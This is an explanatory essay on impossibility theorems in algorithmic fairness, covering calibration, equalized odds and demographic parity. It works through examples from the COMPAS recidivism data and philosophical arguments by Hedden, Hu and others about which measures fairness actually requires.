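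The equation can also break down the gap observed in Broward County, where the false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Black defendants' odds of a new arrest were 1.63 times as high, and among defendants who were arrested again, COMPAS flagged a share 1.38 times as large for Black defendants as for white defendants. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants reduced the gap, multiplying the ratio by 0.85. The three factors multiply to 1.91, so the difference in base rates does not account for the whole gap.

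The theorem has an exception besides equal base rates. If a tool never wrongly flags anyone, its PPV is 100 percent and its false positive rate is zero in every group, whatever the base rates. It can also miss the same share of actual positives in each group. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) gives a small example of such a tool. One group has three people and the other has four, and each includes two actual positives. The tool flags one actual positive in each group and nobody else. It meets predictive parity and equalized odds although it misses half of the actual positives. But unflagged people are more likely to be actual positives in the first group (one of two) than in the second (one of three), a difference that calibration at every score rules out.

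### The same conflict for scores

A flag throws away much of the information in a score, so a finer scale might seem to offer a way out. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that it does not. They combine calibration within groups with two further conditions:

- *Balance for the positive class*: actual positives have the same average score in every group.
- *Balance for the negative class*: actual negatives have the same average score in every group.

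The two balance conditions are a version of equalized odds for scores. If a tool gives only the scores 0 and 1, the average score of the actual negatives is the false positive rate.

The proof begins with calibration, which means that if 100 people in a group have a score of 0.6, 60 of them are actual positives. Their scores also add up to 60. The same is true at every score, so the group's scores add up to its number of actual positives. The group's average score therefore equals its base rate p.

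Now let y be the average score of the actual positives, who make up a share p of the group, and let x be the average score of the actual negatives. The average over the whole group is p, so

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

This gives x = 1 − y for a base rate of 50 percent and x = (3/7)(1 − y) for a base rate of 30 percent. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so both equations can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0. Since scores run from 0 to 1, every actual positive must then score exactly 1 and every actual negative exactly 0, which means the tool must predict perfectly. If the actual positives average 0.7 in both groups, the actual negatives average 0.30 in the group with the 50 percent base rate and 0.129 in the other.

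There are two exceptions. The first is perfect prediction, which requires that people with the same recorded features always have the same outcome. The second is equal base rates, which make the two equations the same. A tool that gives everyone the base rate as a score then meets all three conditions, but it cannot tell people apart. A useful score may still fail. If the features distinguish positives from negatives better in one group than in the other, the most accurate calibrated score will have different averages across the groups among positives and among negatives, even though the base rates match.

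Meeting the conditions only approximately does not help much. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that as the permitted violations shrink towards zero, the case must approach one of the two exceptions. Suppose that scores are exactly calibrated for groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent, and that we allow a difference of five points between the groups in each of the two averages. The equation then requires actual positives to have an average score of at least 0.875 in the first group and 0.825 in the second. If we turn COMPAS into a calibrated score with two levels, flagged and unflagged, Black defendants who were arrested again average only 0.55, and white defendants who were arrested again average only 0.45.

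### Why exact data do not remove the conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the tool has the true share of positives for every combination of features. Real developers have to estimate these shares from a sample, and most proposed data fixes would improve the estimates. The theorem holds even when the shares are exactly right, so more records cannot get around it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the assumption makes their result stronger, because what is impossible with the true shares is also impossible without them.

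They place few other restrictions on the tool. It may randomize, and the features may reveal a person's group. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a computer's. *The impossibility of “fairness”* (2017) also states its version of the result for all predictors, human or algorithmic. Replacing an algorithm with a judge may have other advantages, but it does not remove this conflict. The Carnegie Mellon notes add that we usually do not know the error rates of human judges, so a judge's violations may go unmeasured.

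Extra features can help in principle by bringing a tool closer to perfect prediction, but they have to bring it very close. Di Bello and Gong's simulation showed that adding information without getting that close can widen a gap in error rates.

Rebalancing the training data does not work either. As in the Wisconsin experiments, the tool still assesses the same people, so their base rates do not change.

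A measurement fix is different because it changes the recorded outcome. If two groups' recorded base rates differ only because of label bias, correcting the labels would make the base rates equal and remove this obstacle. But a correction could also leave the base rates unequal, or even move them further apart, and the fairness measures would then still conflict unless prediction were perfect.

Both founding theorems also treat base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops this assumption and lets people's behaviour respond to the algorithm. A tool or policy that changed how often the outcome occurred in each group could also change the conflict over time, but it would do so by changing what people do rather than by correcting the records.

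### Demographic parity conflicts with the other measures too

Demographic parity requires the tool to flag the same share of each group. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different average scores, and therefore different score distributions.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. The share of a group that a tool flags is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR. If both error rates are the same in two groups, the shares flagged differ by

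(difference in base rates) × (1 − FNR − FPR)

If a tool has the same false positive and false negative rates for two groups, it flags both groups at the same rate only if their base rates are equal or if it flags actual positives just as often as actual negatives, which makes it worthless. For example, if the base rates are 50 and 30 percent and the false positive and false negative rates are both 30 percent, the tool flags 50 percent of the first group and 42 percent of the second.

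Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, analyses this conflict and urges developers to check for unequal base rates before relying on demographic parity. The advice matters because many legal and professional frameworks use demographic parity. Part of its appeal is that an auditor can check it without knowing anyone's actual outcome, but without outcomes the auditor cannot measure error rates.

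*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) proves that the conflict between error rates and the meaning of a prediction extends to any number of outcomes and groups. For example, a hospital might use a model to sort patients from several ethnic groups into low, medium and high need. The model cannot both treat patients with the same actual need alike across groups and give its categories the same meaning in every group if three conditions hold: one group's mix of actual need differs from that of the whole patient population, the model puts some of that group's members in a category such as "high need", and it sometimes puts patients of every actual level of need in that same category.

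### Keeping calibration and equalizing one kind of error

A court might insist on calibration but settle for equalizing only one kind of error across groups, such as the average score of people who do not reoffend. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) worked out when this is possible and what has to be given up to achieve it.

Each group's scores can be plotted as a point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows x, the average score of the actual negatives, and the vertical axis shows 1 − y, where y is the average score of the actual positives. Perfect prediction is the point where both are zero. Every calibrated set of scores for a group lies on the straight line from that point to the point where everyone in the group gets the base rate, p. The line's slope is (1 − p)/p, so two groups with different base rates have different lines, which meet only at perfect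 prediction. Short of perfect prediction, a developer can give both groups the same x or the same y, but not both. Similarly, one weighted combination of x and 1 − y can be equal across groups, but if a second, different combination is also equal, the tool must be perfect.

To equalize one kind of error, the developer usually has to make the scores worse for the group that the tool serves better. The developer replaces the scores of some randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate. Everyone's scores remain calibrated, and Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated method achieves this equality with fewer errors, provided nobody can improve the original scores. They find this solution unsatisfactory because it helps nobody in the worse-served group and discards information about people chosen at random.

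Sometimes even this is impossible. If actual negatives have an average score of 0.30 in group A and 0.129 in group B, raising B's average to 0.30 would mean giving every member of B the group's base rate of 0.30 as a score. The tool would then no longer distinguish between them. If A's average were any higher, no calibrated score for B could match it.

Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three data sets. On census data, they could equalize the average shortfall in score for high-earning men and women, but this widened the gap in average score between low-earning men and women. On heart disease data, middle-aged and older patients already had nearly the same weighted error, so equalizing it required little sacrifice. On COMPAS data, they could not equalize the average scores of Black and white non-reoffenders, because white defendants would have needed scores worse than giving them all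 the base rate.

The recommended fix for COMPAS is to collect more records or more informative features for Black defendants. The theorems are no reason to avoid this fix, but it will not completely close the gap in error rates while both groups' scores stay calibrated and imperfect.

### Weaker conditions than calibration

Calibration requires scores to be accurate as well as comparable across groups. If only half of the people with a score of 0.8 reoffend, the score violates calibration, even if that proportion is the same in every group. Someone might object that this is a fault in accuracy, not in fairness, and that the conflict arises only because calibration is too strict.

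*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) tests a weaker condition than calibration, which Eva had proposed earlier. *Base rate tracking* requires only that the difference between a group's average score and its base rate be the same in every group. A calibrated tool always satisfies it, because the difference is zero in every group. But a tool can also satisfy it while overestimating risk in every group. In one of their examples, a group with a base rate of 2/3 has an average score of 5/6, and a group with a base rate of 1/3 has an average score of 1/2, so both averages are too high by 1/6.

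The conflict remains. A group's average score is p·y + (1 − p)·x. Subtracting p and rearranging gives

average score − base rate = x − p(x + 1 − y)

If x, y and the left-hand side are the same in both groups, then p(x + 1 − y) must be the same too. So either the base rates are equal, or x + 1 − y is zero, which again means that every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0. Stewart and colleagues also proved the result for a version that compares ratios instead of differences.

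Another weaker condition requires only that a given score correspond to the same actual risk in every group, even if the score misstates that risk. Nielsen and Stewart report that, for yes-or-no predictions, this too is incompatible with equal error rates, apart from the familiar exceptions and tools that are wrong about everyone. They found a very weak condition that is compatible with equal error rates, which requires only that a group's base rate lie between its lowest and highest scores. They also warn that writers use the names "calibration" and "equalized odds" for several different conditions, and that some have misreported the theorems as a result.

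Stewart (2022) showed in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* that conflicts can also arise between different ways of dividing people into groups. Suppose that four groups of equal size have base rates of 30 percent for Black women and white men, and 50 percent for Black men and white women. The base rate is then 40 percent for Black people, white people, women and men. Giving everyone a score of 0.4 meets all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions by race and by sex. But the score is too high for Black women and too low for Black men, and no imperfect score can meet the three conditions for all four groups. Nielsen and Stewart show that a score calibrated for every possible grouping must be perfect, because a single person is also a group, with a base rate of either 0 or 1.

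### Unequal difficulty, small samples and limited models

Choosing a single measure would avoid all these conflicts, but Than (2026) argues in *No-Free-Fairness* that even one measure can be impossible to satisfy, or possible only by giving something else up. Than's measure is the average cost of the tool's decisions outside a group divided by their average cost within it. The cost can be the error rate or any other undesirable quantity that is never negative. A ratio of 1 means that the average cost is the same inside and outside the group.

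The first of Than's three theorems assumes that even the best possible rule makes some mistakes in one group. It extends Chen and colleagues' result about noise to other kinds of loss and sets a minimum for the overall loss. For example, if the best rule is wrong for 20 percent of the group, equal error rates require a rate of at least 20 percent for everyone, even if the rate outside the group could be lower. Than's summary that any decision rule is "either bad or unfair" goes too far. If the best rule makes mistakes equally often inside and outside the group, it already has a ratio of 1, and requiring equality doesn't increase the loss.

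In the second theorem, the features fully determine the outcome, so a perfect rule exists, but the developer has only a finite sample to learn it from. Than proves that for every learning method there is some population in which the expected ratio is at least 1/4. To keep the ratio from becoming extremely large when the group's cost is tiny, Than replaces any cost below a set minimum with that minimum. The theorem covers every possible pattern of outcomes, including those with no regularity to learn, so it describes the worst case. Than also suggests that the theorem proves more about fairness than it does. Since 1 means equality, a ratio of at least 1/4 is compatible with perfectly equal treatment. Than further concludes that strict fairness can require exponentially many records, but this comes from letting the minimum shrink very slowly as records accumulate. The minimum is part of the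 measure, and changing it does not affect how fast a method learns.

The third theorem extends the first to a developer who can choose only from a limited class of models. If no model in the class performs well for one group, equal performance across groups requires worse performance for other groups, even with unlimited and accurate data. A more flexible model may remove this limit.

Than's three sources of inequality correspond roughly to Chen and colleagues' noise, variance and bias, so the same remedies apply.

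### The Pokémon theorem and the source of unfairness

Developers often test a model against a checklist of fairness criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that when the groups' features have different distributions, a model that passes every test on a finite checklist still violates some other criterion.

In the basic version, each item on the checklist compares the average of some quantity in two groups. For demographic parity, the quantity is 1 for a flagged person and 0 for anyone else. Suppose a developer compares the groups' average age and average number of arrests and finds no difference. One group may still have more very young and very old people, and comparing the share of each group under 20 would reveal this. The developer can add that comparison and pass it too, but the groups may still differ in some other way.

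The proof is geometric. A mean embedding represents each group's whole distribution of features as a single vector, in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. Subtracting one group's vector from the other's gives a difference vector, which is zero only if the distributions are identical. Each fairness criterion is a direction in the same space, and a model satisfies the criterion if the difference vector is perpendicular to that direction. Even if the model satisfies every criterion on the list, a nonzero difference vector has a direction of its own, and the model violates the criterion for that direction. Matsui Smola and Smola extend the argument to equal error rates and calibration by comparing other distributions, such as the distribution of features among people with the same outcome.

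This theorem does not require a difference in base rates, so it applies more widely than the earlier ones, but its conclusion is weaker. The criterion that remains violated might compare the averages of some complicated function of age and arrests that nobody would consider a matter of fairness. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a remaining difference matters for a decision depends on the application. The differences may also be small. On the COMPAS data, the two researchers could no longer measure any difference after satisfying just the two best criteria. The theorem is a good reason not to treat passing a checklist of fairness criteria as proof that two groups are alike, but it does not show that every model seriously wrongs someone.

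Matsui Smola and Smola then consider checklists with infinitely many items, long enough to fully establish one of three properties: that scores have the same distribution in both groups, that they have the same distribution among people with the same outcome, or that a given score means the same in both groups. When base rates differ, a useful score can have two of these properties only if it is perfect, as the classical conflict results also show. They also give a bound for scores that satisfy only some of the criteria. If a calibrated score satisfies the best m criteria for equal error rates, its average distance from the true outcome is at most 1 / (√(m + 1) × d), where d is the difference in base rates. For base rates of 50 and 30 percent, this bound is 0.5 after 99 criteria. Giving everyone in the first group that group's base rate as a score already produces an average distance of 0.5,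 so the bound is of little use for a short checklist.

Another of their theorems applies to attempts to make the data themselves fair. Some researchers recode people's features to hide which group they belong to while keeping the information that predicts the outcome. If base rates differ, and the recoded features have the same distribution in both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome, then they cannot predict the outcome at all. Partial recoding can keep some predictive power, but some disparity between the groups remains. For a yes-or-no decision, the gap in the share flagged plus the larger of the gaps in the two error rates must be at least the difference in base rates times (1 − FNR − FPR), using either group's error rates. The tool in the earlier example had equal error rates of 30 percent and flagged 50 and 42 percent of the two groups, so its sum was eight points,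 exactly the minimum. Matsui Smola and Smola tested three recoding methods on COMPAS and two sets of income data. No method got below the minimum, and most results were well above it.

Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that unfairness "originates in the data, not in the algorithm", because if the two groups had identical distributions, any model that did not use group membership would satisfy every criterion. This is true, but the choice of algorithm still matters. With the same two distributions, one threshold for everybody and a separate threshold for each group can produce very different gaps in error rates. They write that impossibility "does not let algorithm designers off the hook", since designers decide which differences to accept in return for useful predictions.

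"The data" in their conclusion means how features and outcomes are distributed in the two groups, not the quality of the records. Suppose that one group of defendants is on average five years younger than another and that every date of birth on file is correct. The distributions differ, so the theorem applies even though the records contain no errors. If some of the dates were wrong, correcting them might make the groups look more alike or less alike. Better data can remove the part of a difference that comes from faulty or missing records. The rest would remain unless someone falsified the records or the groups themselves changed.

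## Do the impossibility theorems show that unfairness is unavoidable?

The impossibility theorems show that unfairness is unavoidable only if fairness requires satisfying all of the conflicting measures, and it probably does not. Many scholars have still concluded that unfairness is unavoidable. One wrote that "there is no such thing as an unbiased program", and others that complete race or gender neutrality is unachievable. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) quotes several such claims and argues that they rest on a mistaken premise, since a perfectly fair predictor can violate almost all of the measures.

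### People, coins and rooms

The philosopher Hedden invents a predictor that is plainly fair and checks which measures of fairness it violates. A single fair predictor that violates a measure is enough to show that fairness does not require that measure. Hedden uses an invented predictor because people disagree about whether any real one is fair.

Everyone in a population receives a random coin and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The coins are weighted differently, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts that their coin will land heads if the score is above one half. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

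Suppose that room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose also that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. Ten of the 20 people in each room then get heads. With heads as the "positive" outcome, these are the ten measures other than calibration that Hedden collected from the literature:

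| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of actual positives | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of actual negatives | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Flagged people who are positive | 75% | 60% |
| Unflagged people who are negative | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| All errors, as a share of the room | 20% | 40% |
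| Share flagged | 60% | 50% |
| Number flagged divided by number of actual positives | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The predictor satisfies calibration, because a coin labelled 0.6 has a 60 percent chance of landing heads in either room, but it violates all ten of the other criteria. The theorems do not make these violations unavoidable, since the two rooms have equal base rates. The violations arise because the coins in room A have chances of heads further from one half, which makes their flips easier to predict.

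Hedden asks whether a predictor is unfair to people because of the group they belong to. He argues that even if we paid people according to their scores and results, nobody would be treated differently because of their room. This is his reply to the objection that predictions about coins cannot be unfair because nothing depends on them.

The example shows only that calibration passes this test, not that fairness requires it. Hedden argues for that requirement separately, on the ground that without calibration the same score would mean different risks in different groups. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar argument. Calibration can conflict with another popular idea of fairness, that a predictor should not use people's groups. Suppose the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10 percent chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30 percent chance. Only a predictor that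 uses the room can then be calibrated. Hedden would be inclined to keep calibration and let the predictor use groups.

### One threshold, unequal error rates

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) define a person's true risk as the probability of the outcome given that person's recorded features. They argue that even if a court knew everyone's true risk exactly and applied one threshold to all, its error rates would generally differ between real groups.

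To see why, suppose that everyone has a risk of either 60 or 20 percent and that the court flags everyone above 50 percent. The two groups have 1,000 people each and differ only in how many of them are at each level:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 60 percent risk, all flagged | 500 | 200 |
| People at 20 percent risk, none flagged | 500 | 800 |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| Flagged people who are positive | 60% | 60% |
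| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |

The pattern resembles the one ProPublica found for COMPAS, but the court treats people with the same risk alike. Group A has the higher false positive rate because more of its members are at 60 percent risk, and four in ten of those people are negatives.

Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. A test for a double standard should compare people at the margin, meaning the least risky person the court flags in each group. If those two people are equally risky, the court is applying the same standard. Error rates also depend on everyone further from the margin, so they can differ without a double standard, or match despite one.

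Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of arrest for a new violent offense in the Broward County data, where 21 percent of Black and 12 percent of white defendants had such an arrest. They assumed that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies detaining everyone with a risk of at least 25 percent. Given that trade-off, the best way to equalize false positive rates would be to detain white defendants from a risk of 17 percent and Black defendants from 31 percent. (The paper prints these two numbers in reverse, but that would widen the gap in false positive rates, and it later describes the standard for white defendants as too strict.) A white defendant with a 20 percent risk would be jailed, while a Black defendant with a 30 percent risk would be released. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so the harm from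 releasing riskier Black defendants would fall mainly on Black communities.

Their case for a single threshold assumes that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it. They concede that separate thresholds might be justified if detention harmed Black defendants more than white ones. But the thresholds would then be chosen because of the difference in harm, and they would not necessarily equalize the error rates.

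### People are not coins

Hedden admits that the rooms differ from races and genders in important ways. Nobody has oppressed people for being in room A, and being there has no effect on anyone's coin. Race and gender affect both what people do and what an algorithm can observe about them. Real groups with equal base rates probably also have more similar risks than the two rooms do.

Hedden replies that one counterexample is enough, however artificial, and that coins are not essential to it. The example could instead use real people, randomly assigned to two rooms, and a calibrated algorithm that predicts loan defaults. Injustice may have shaped these people's finances, but the algorithm is not unfair to anyone because of their room, even though it may violate all ten measures between the rooms.

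This defeats the claim that error rates must be equal between any two groups. Someone could still hold that error rates must be equal between races, because wrong flags add to the burdens of already disadvantaged people. The random-rooms example cannot test this narrower claim because it leaves out the history on which the claim depends. But defenders of the claim do have to explain why that history calls for equal error rates rather than, say, milder consequences for the people flagged.

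The labels on the coins create a second difficulty, because a label contains everything there is to know about a coin's chances, whereas a person's "true risk" depends on which features someone chose to record. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants. Within each zip code, Black and white applicants default equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in zip codes with more defaults. The bank scores people by zip code alone and ignores their income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated for both groups and it applies the same threshold to everyone, yet it refuses loans to many Black applicants who would qualify on their full records. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

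A bank could do the same by accident if it didn't collect the right features. The argument for one threshold therefore depends on how good the features behind the scores are. Collecting the missing features can remove real unfairness, even if the error rates remain unequal.

### What does a score mean for one person?

Hedden spares calibration because it seems to guarantee that a score means the same thing whoever receives it. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, denies that it can guarantee this, because everyone belongs to many groups at once. In Hu's example, a tool has given a score of 8 to equal numbers of people in eight groups. The table shows the share of each group that has the outcome:

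| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

A score of 8 means an 80 percent chance for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, so the tool is calibrated by race and by age. But the same score means a 92.5 percent chance for men and a 67.5 percent chance for women. Emily is a white woman of 20 with a score of 8. Her chance is 80 percent if we consider only her race, 67.5 percent if we consider only her sex, and 70 percent if we consider her race, sex and age together. Statisticians call this the *reference class problem*. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and we can't tell from the rates alone which one applies to her.

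A COMPAS score of seven meant almost the same risk for Black and white defendants, but Corbett-Davies and Goel report that fewer than 50 percent of women with that score reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of men. A judge who trusted the score because it was calibrated by race would have overestimated women's risk of reoffending.

Calibrating the tool for more groups reduces the problem, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group. Discovering the right group for each person would not help either, because we could then look up that group's rate directly and would no longer need calibration to interpret the score.

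A defender could instead claim only that, on average, women with a score of 8 are as likely to have the outcome as men with a score of 8. Hu thinks this offers little comfort to the people being scored, since they are individuals rather than averages. Hu makes the same objection to base rate tracking, the weaker measure that the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed, because it also draws conclusions about how to treat a group's members from the group's rate.

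Hu also distrusts arguments from invented cases, including one of Eva's against calibration. Eva imagines a tool that scores drivers by their credit history. Among old drivers, 2 in 80 of those with good credit and 4 in 80 of those with bad credit have the predicted outcome, say an accident. Among young drivers, 3 in 80 do, whatever their credit. The tool gives everyone with good credit a score of 1/20 and everyone with bad credit a score of 1/10. It is not calibrated by age, but its errors favour the young at one score and the old at the other, so Eva judges it fair to both. Hu thinks it is unfair to the young, because it sorts them by credit, which has no bearing on their accidents. If philosophers disagree even about a case with two features, intuitions about such cases are a weak guide to tools that use hundreds of features.

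If fairness does not require calibration either, the theorems describe conflicts between measures that a fair tool need not satisfy, so they still do not show that unfairness is unavoidable. Hu's argument does mean that a company cannot prove its tool is fair by showing that it is calibrated by race. Hu leaves open that there may be other reasons to want calibration, such as finding faults.

### Defences of error rates

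Hedden allows that a violated measure can be evidence of unfairness, and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends error rates on roughly this ground. According to Hedden, Hellman compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. A large difference between the groups' ratios suggests that a tool errs toward caution with one group and toward leniency with the other. For COMPAS the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the tool appears to err toward caution with Black defendants and toward leniency with white defendants.

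But in the example with risks of 60 and 20 percent, the ratios are 1.3 and 0.2 even though the court applied one standard to exactly known risks. A gap in the ratio is therefore only a reason to investigate whether the groups faced different thresholds, whether the labels were biased, and whether the developer left out useful features.

The philosopher David Gray Grant, whom Hu also lists among the defenders of error rates, goes further and argues that procedural fairness, or fairness in how an institution reaches its decisions, requires a revised version of equalized odds. If Grant is right and fairness also requires calibration, some unfairness is unavoidable wherever the two requirements conflict.

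The philosophers Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King argue that fairness depends on whether a decision-maker is equally concerned about the people in each group. Someone who cares less about wrongly jailing Black defendants than other defendants will set a lower risk threshold for jailing them, which is where the unfairness shows. This would explain why a gap in error rates is alarming, since unequal concern would usually produce one, and also why the gap alone does not prove unfairness.

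Hardt and colleagues defended requiring equal error rates on practical grounds, arguing that it gives developers a reason to collect better information about the group for which their tool works worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a high false positive rate does not show that a tool has poor information. They tested how often their Broward County model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who was arrested again than to one who was not. It did so for 76 percent of pairs of Black defendants and 75 percent of pairs of white defendants, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The model was as informative about Black defendants as about white defendants, even though Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate.

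Worse information could even close the gap in false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel replaced the scores of high-risk and low-risk Black defendants with their shared average, which moved more and more of them below the threshold. The false positive rates became equal when the probability had fallen from 76 to 57 percent. The Black defendants still detained at that point would have been detained because of bad luck rather than because they were the riskiest.

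A false positive rate can also improve while a group's situation gets worse. Suppose a court detains 100 of the 400 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a rate of 25 percent. Prosecutors then start charging people for minor drug offenses, which brings in another 100 low-risk Black defendants, whom the court releases. If none of them reoffend, the rate drops to 20 percent, although 100 more people now face charges.

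### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

People who want both calibration and equal error rates can have a version of each if they give up something else. The theorems show that a single score, or a single set of flags, cannot satisfy both. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, instead require calibration in the score and equal error rates in the flags produced by applying a cutoff to it.

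If groups A and B have base rates of 50 and 30 percent, and a tool's false positive and false negative rates are both 30 percent in each group, then 70 percent of the people it flags in A and 50 percent of those it flags in B are actual positives. Among the people it does not flag, 30 percent in A and 15.5 percent in B are actual positives. If each person's score is the rate for their group and category, A's members score 0.70 or 0.30 and B's score 0.50 or 0.155. These scores are calibrated. A judge who flags everyone with a score of at least 0.5, without looking at their group, will flag the same people as the tool did, with error rates of 30 percent in both groups.

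The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still holds, because the average score of the actual negatives is 0.42 in A and 0.26 in B. Reich and Vijaykumar give up equal average scores and keep equal error rates at one cutoff.

Reich and Vijaykumar prove that this is possible only if, in every group, the share of actual positives is at least the cutoff among flagged people and below the cutoff among the rest. If the judge's cutoff were 0.6, the example would fail, because only half of B's flagged members are actual positives. More informative features make the condition easier to meet, so better data do help to reconcile the measures here.

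On the COMPAS data, Reich and Vijaykumar's method removed the gap in error rates between Black and white defendants at a cutoff of 0.54 while keeping the scores calibrated. They also tried a milder version on a US national survey, predicting who would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. They imagined a cautious lender who wanted to give reliable payers the same chance of a loan whatever their education. The most accurate model approved 79.5 percent of reliable payers with more education and 66.1 percent of those with less. Their method approved 72.7 percent in both groups and raised the lender's loss by about 3 percent. Leaving out sensitive features, as many lenders do, would have raised the loss by about 14 percent and lowered the approval rates to 60.3 and 51.8 percent.

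In return, the method gives up predictive parity. In the example, a flag means a 70 percent chance of the outcome in A and a 50 percent chance in B. The method also loses some accuracy, changes some people's scores at random, and works only for one known cutoff or a narrow range around it. It blurs scores by moving people towards the average of others in their group. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that a bank could use the same technique to discriminate while keeping its scores calibrated. An audit for calibration would not distinguish scores blurred to exclude a minority from scores blurred to equalize error rates.

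*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) takes the opposite route. It starts from scores that are calibrated in each group and turns them into decisions. Among the people flagged, the share of actual positives is the same in every group, and the same is true among the people not flagged. If the scores are off by at most three percentage points, the gap between the groups in either share is at most six. The method gives up equal error rates, as Chouldechova's equation requires when base rates differ.

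### Weaker measures

Another approach is to weaken calibration until it no longer conflicts with equal error rates. Nielsen and Stewart do this with a condition they call *Spanning*, which requires a group's base rate to lie between its lowest and highest scores. A tool violates Spanning if, for example, a quarter of a group reoffends but every member has a score above 0.25. The tool then overestimates the group's overall risk, which can be seen without comparing the group to any other.

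In their simplest example of compatibility, each of two groups has three people, with one actual positive in the first group and two in the second. Every positive scores 2/3 and every negative scores 1/3. Average scores for positives and for negatives match across the groups, and the base rates of 1/3 and 2/3 lie within the range of scores. But these scores separate positives from negatives perfectly, so a cutoff of one half would make no mistakes. The same is true of all their examples that use graded scores.

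Spanning permits tools that make mistakes because it is a weak condition. A tool that gives only the scores 0 and 1 satisfies Spanning whenever it flags some but not all of each group, however inaccurate those flags are. A tool with graded scores can satisfy Spanning while overestimating the risk of nearly everyone in a group, as long as it gives one person a score at or below the base rate. Nielsen and Stewart acknowledge that the condition is weak and propose it as one requirement among others. Anyone who replaces calibration with Spanning gives up most of what made calibration useful to a judge.

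The conflict may also be weaker for other kinds of prediction. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) extends the measures to numerical outcomes, such as an amount of money, and finds that the impossibility holds for them only under certain conditions.

### Allowing small gaps

Most institutions would accept nearly equal error rates. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The Possibility of Fairness* that when such small gaps are allowed, several fairness measures are much easier to satisfy together than researchers had believed.

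They begin with overall accuracy instead of predictive parity. Suppose that the base rates differ by 20 points and that the groups may differ by up to five points in accuracy and in each error rate. By their formula, three quarters of all possible combinations of false positive and false negative rates are then feasible. This is less surprising than it sounds. If two groups have the same error rates, their accuracies differ by

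(difference in base rates) × (FPR − FNR)

If a tool's false positive rate equals its false negative rate, and both rates are the same in two groups, then its accuracy is also the same in both groups, even if their base rates differ. The impossibility theorems do not rule out having equal error rates and equal accuracy together.

Predictive parity is the harder case. For it, Bell and colleagues counted the feasible combinations by computer and found many with gaps of up to five points, as long as the base rates differed by less than about 20 points. Feasible combinations were more common when the base rates were near 50 percent and when flags were more often correct.

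They then examined five real data sets, including school exams in Ukraine, loans in Taiwan and a survey of American households. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of dividing people into groups, they asked whether a list of people existed that met all three conditions, with 30 percent of the people on it wrongly flagged. In 29 cases, such a list existed for at least one length. Whether one existed did not depend only on the size of the gap in base rates. No list worked for Ukrainian students' results in German, where the rural and urban base rates were 27 and 9 percent. Lists of up to 55 percent of the population worked for an outcome concerning travel time, where the base rates ranged from 49 to 69 percent across races.

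However, the computer chose the people while knowing their outcomes. A real model has to choose them by their features, and it may be unable to find a suitable list even when one exists. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model remains an open problem.

The test is also easy to pass when an agency flags very few people. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50 and 30 percent, and that an agency flags 50 people in each, 35 of them correctly. The false positive rates are 3.0 and 2.1 percent, and the false negative rates are 93 and 88 percent. Every gap is below five points because the agency flags so few people. An agency with only 100 places on a programme may have no choice but to flag so few, but a court would not accept a tool that missed about nine in ten of the people it was looking for.

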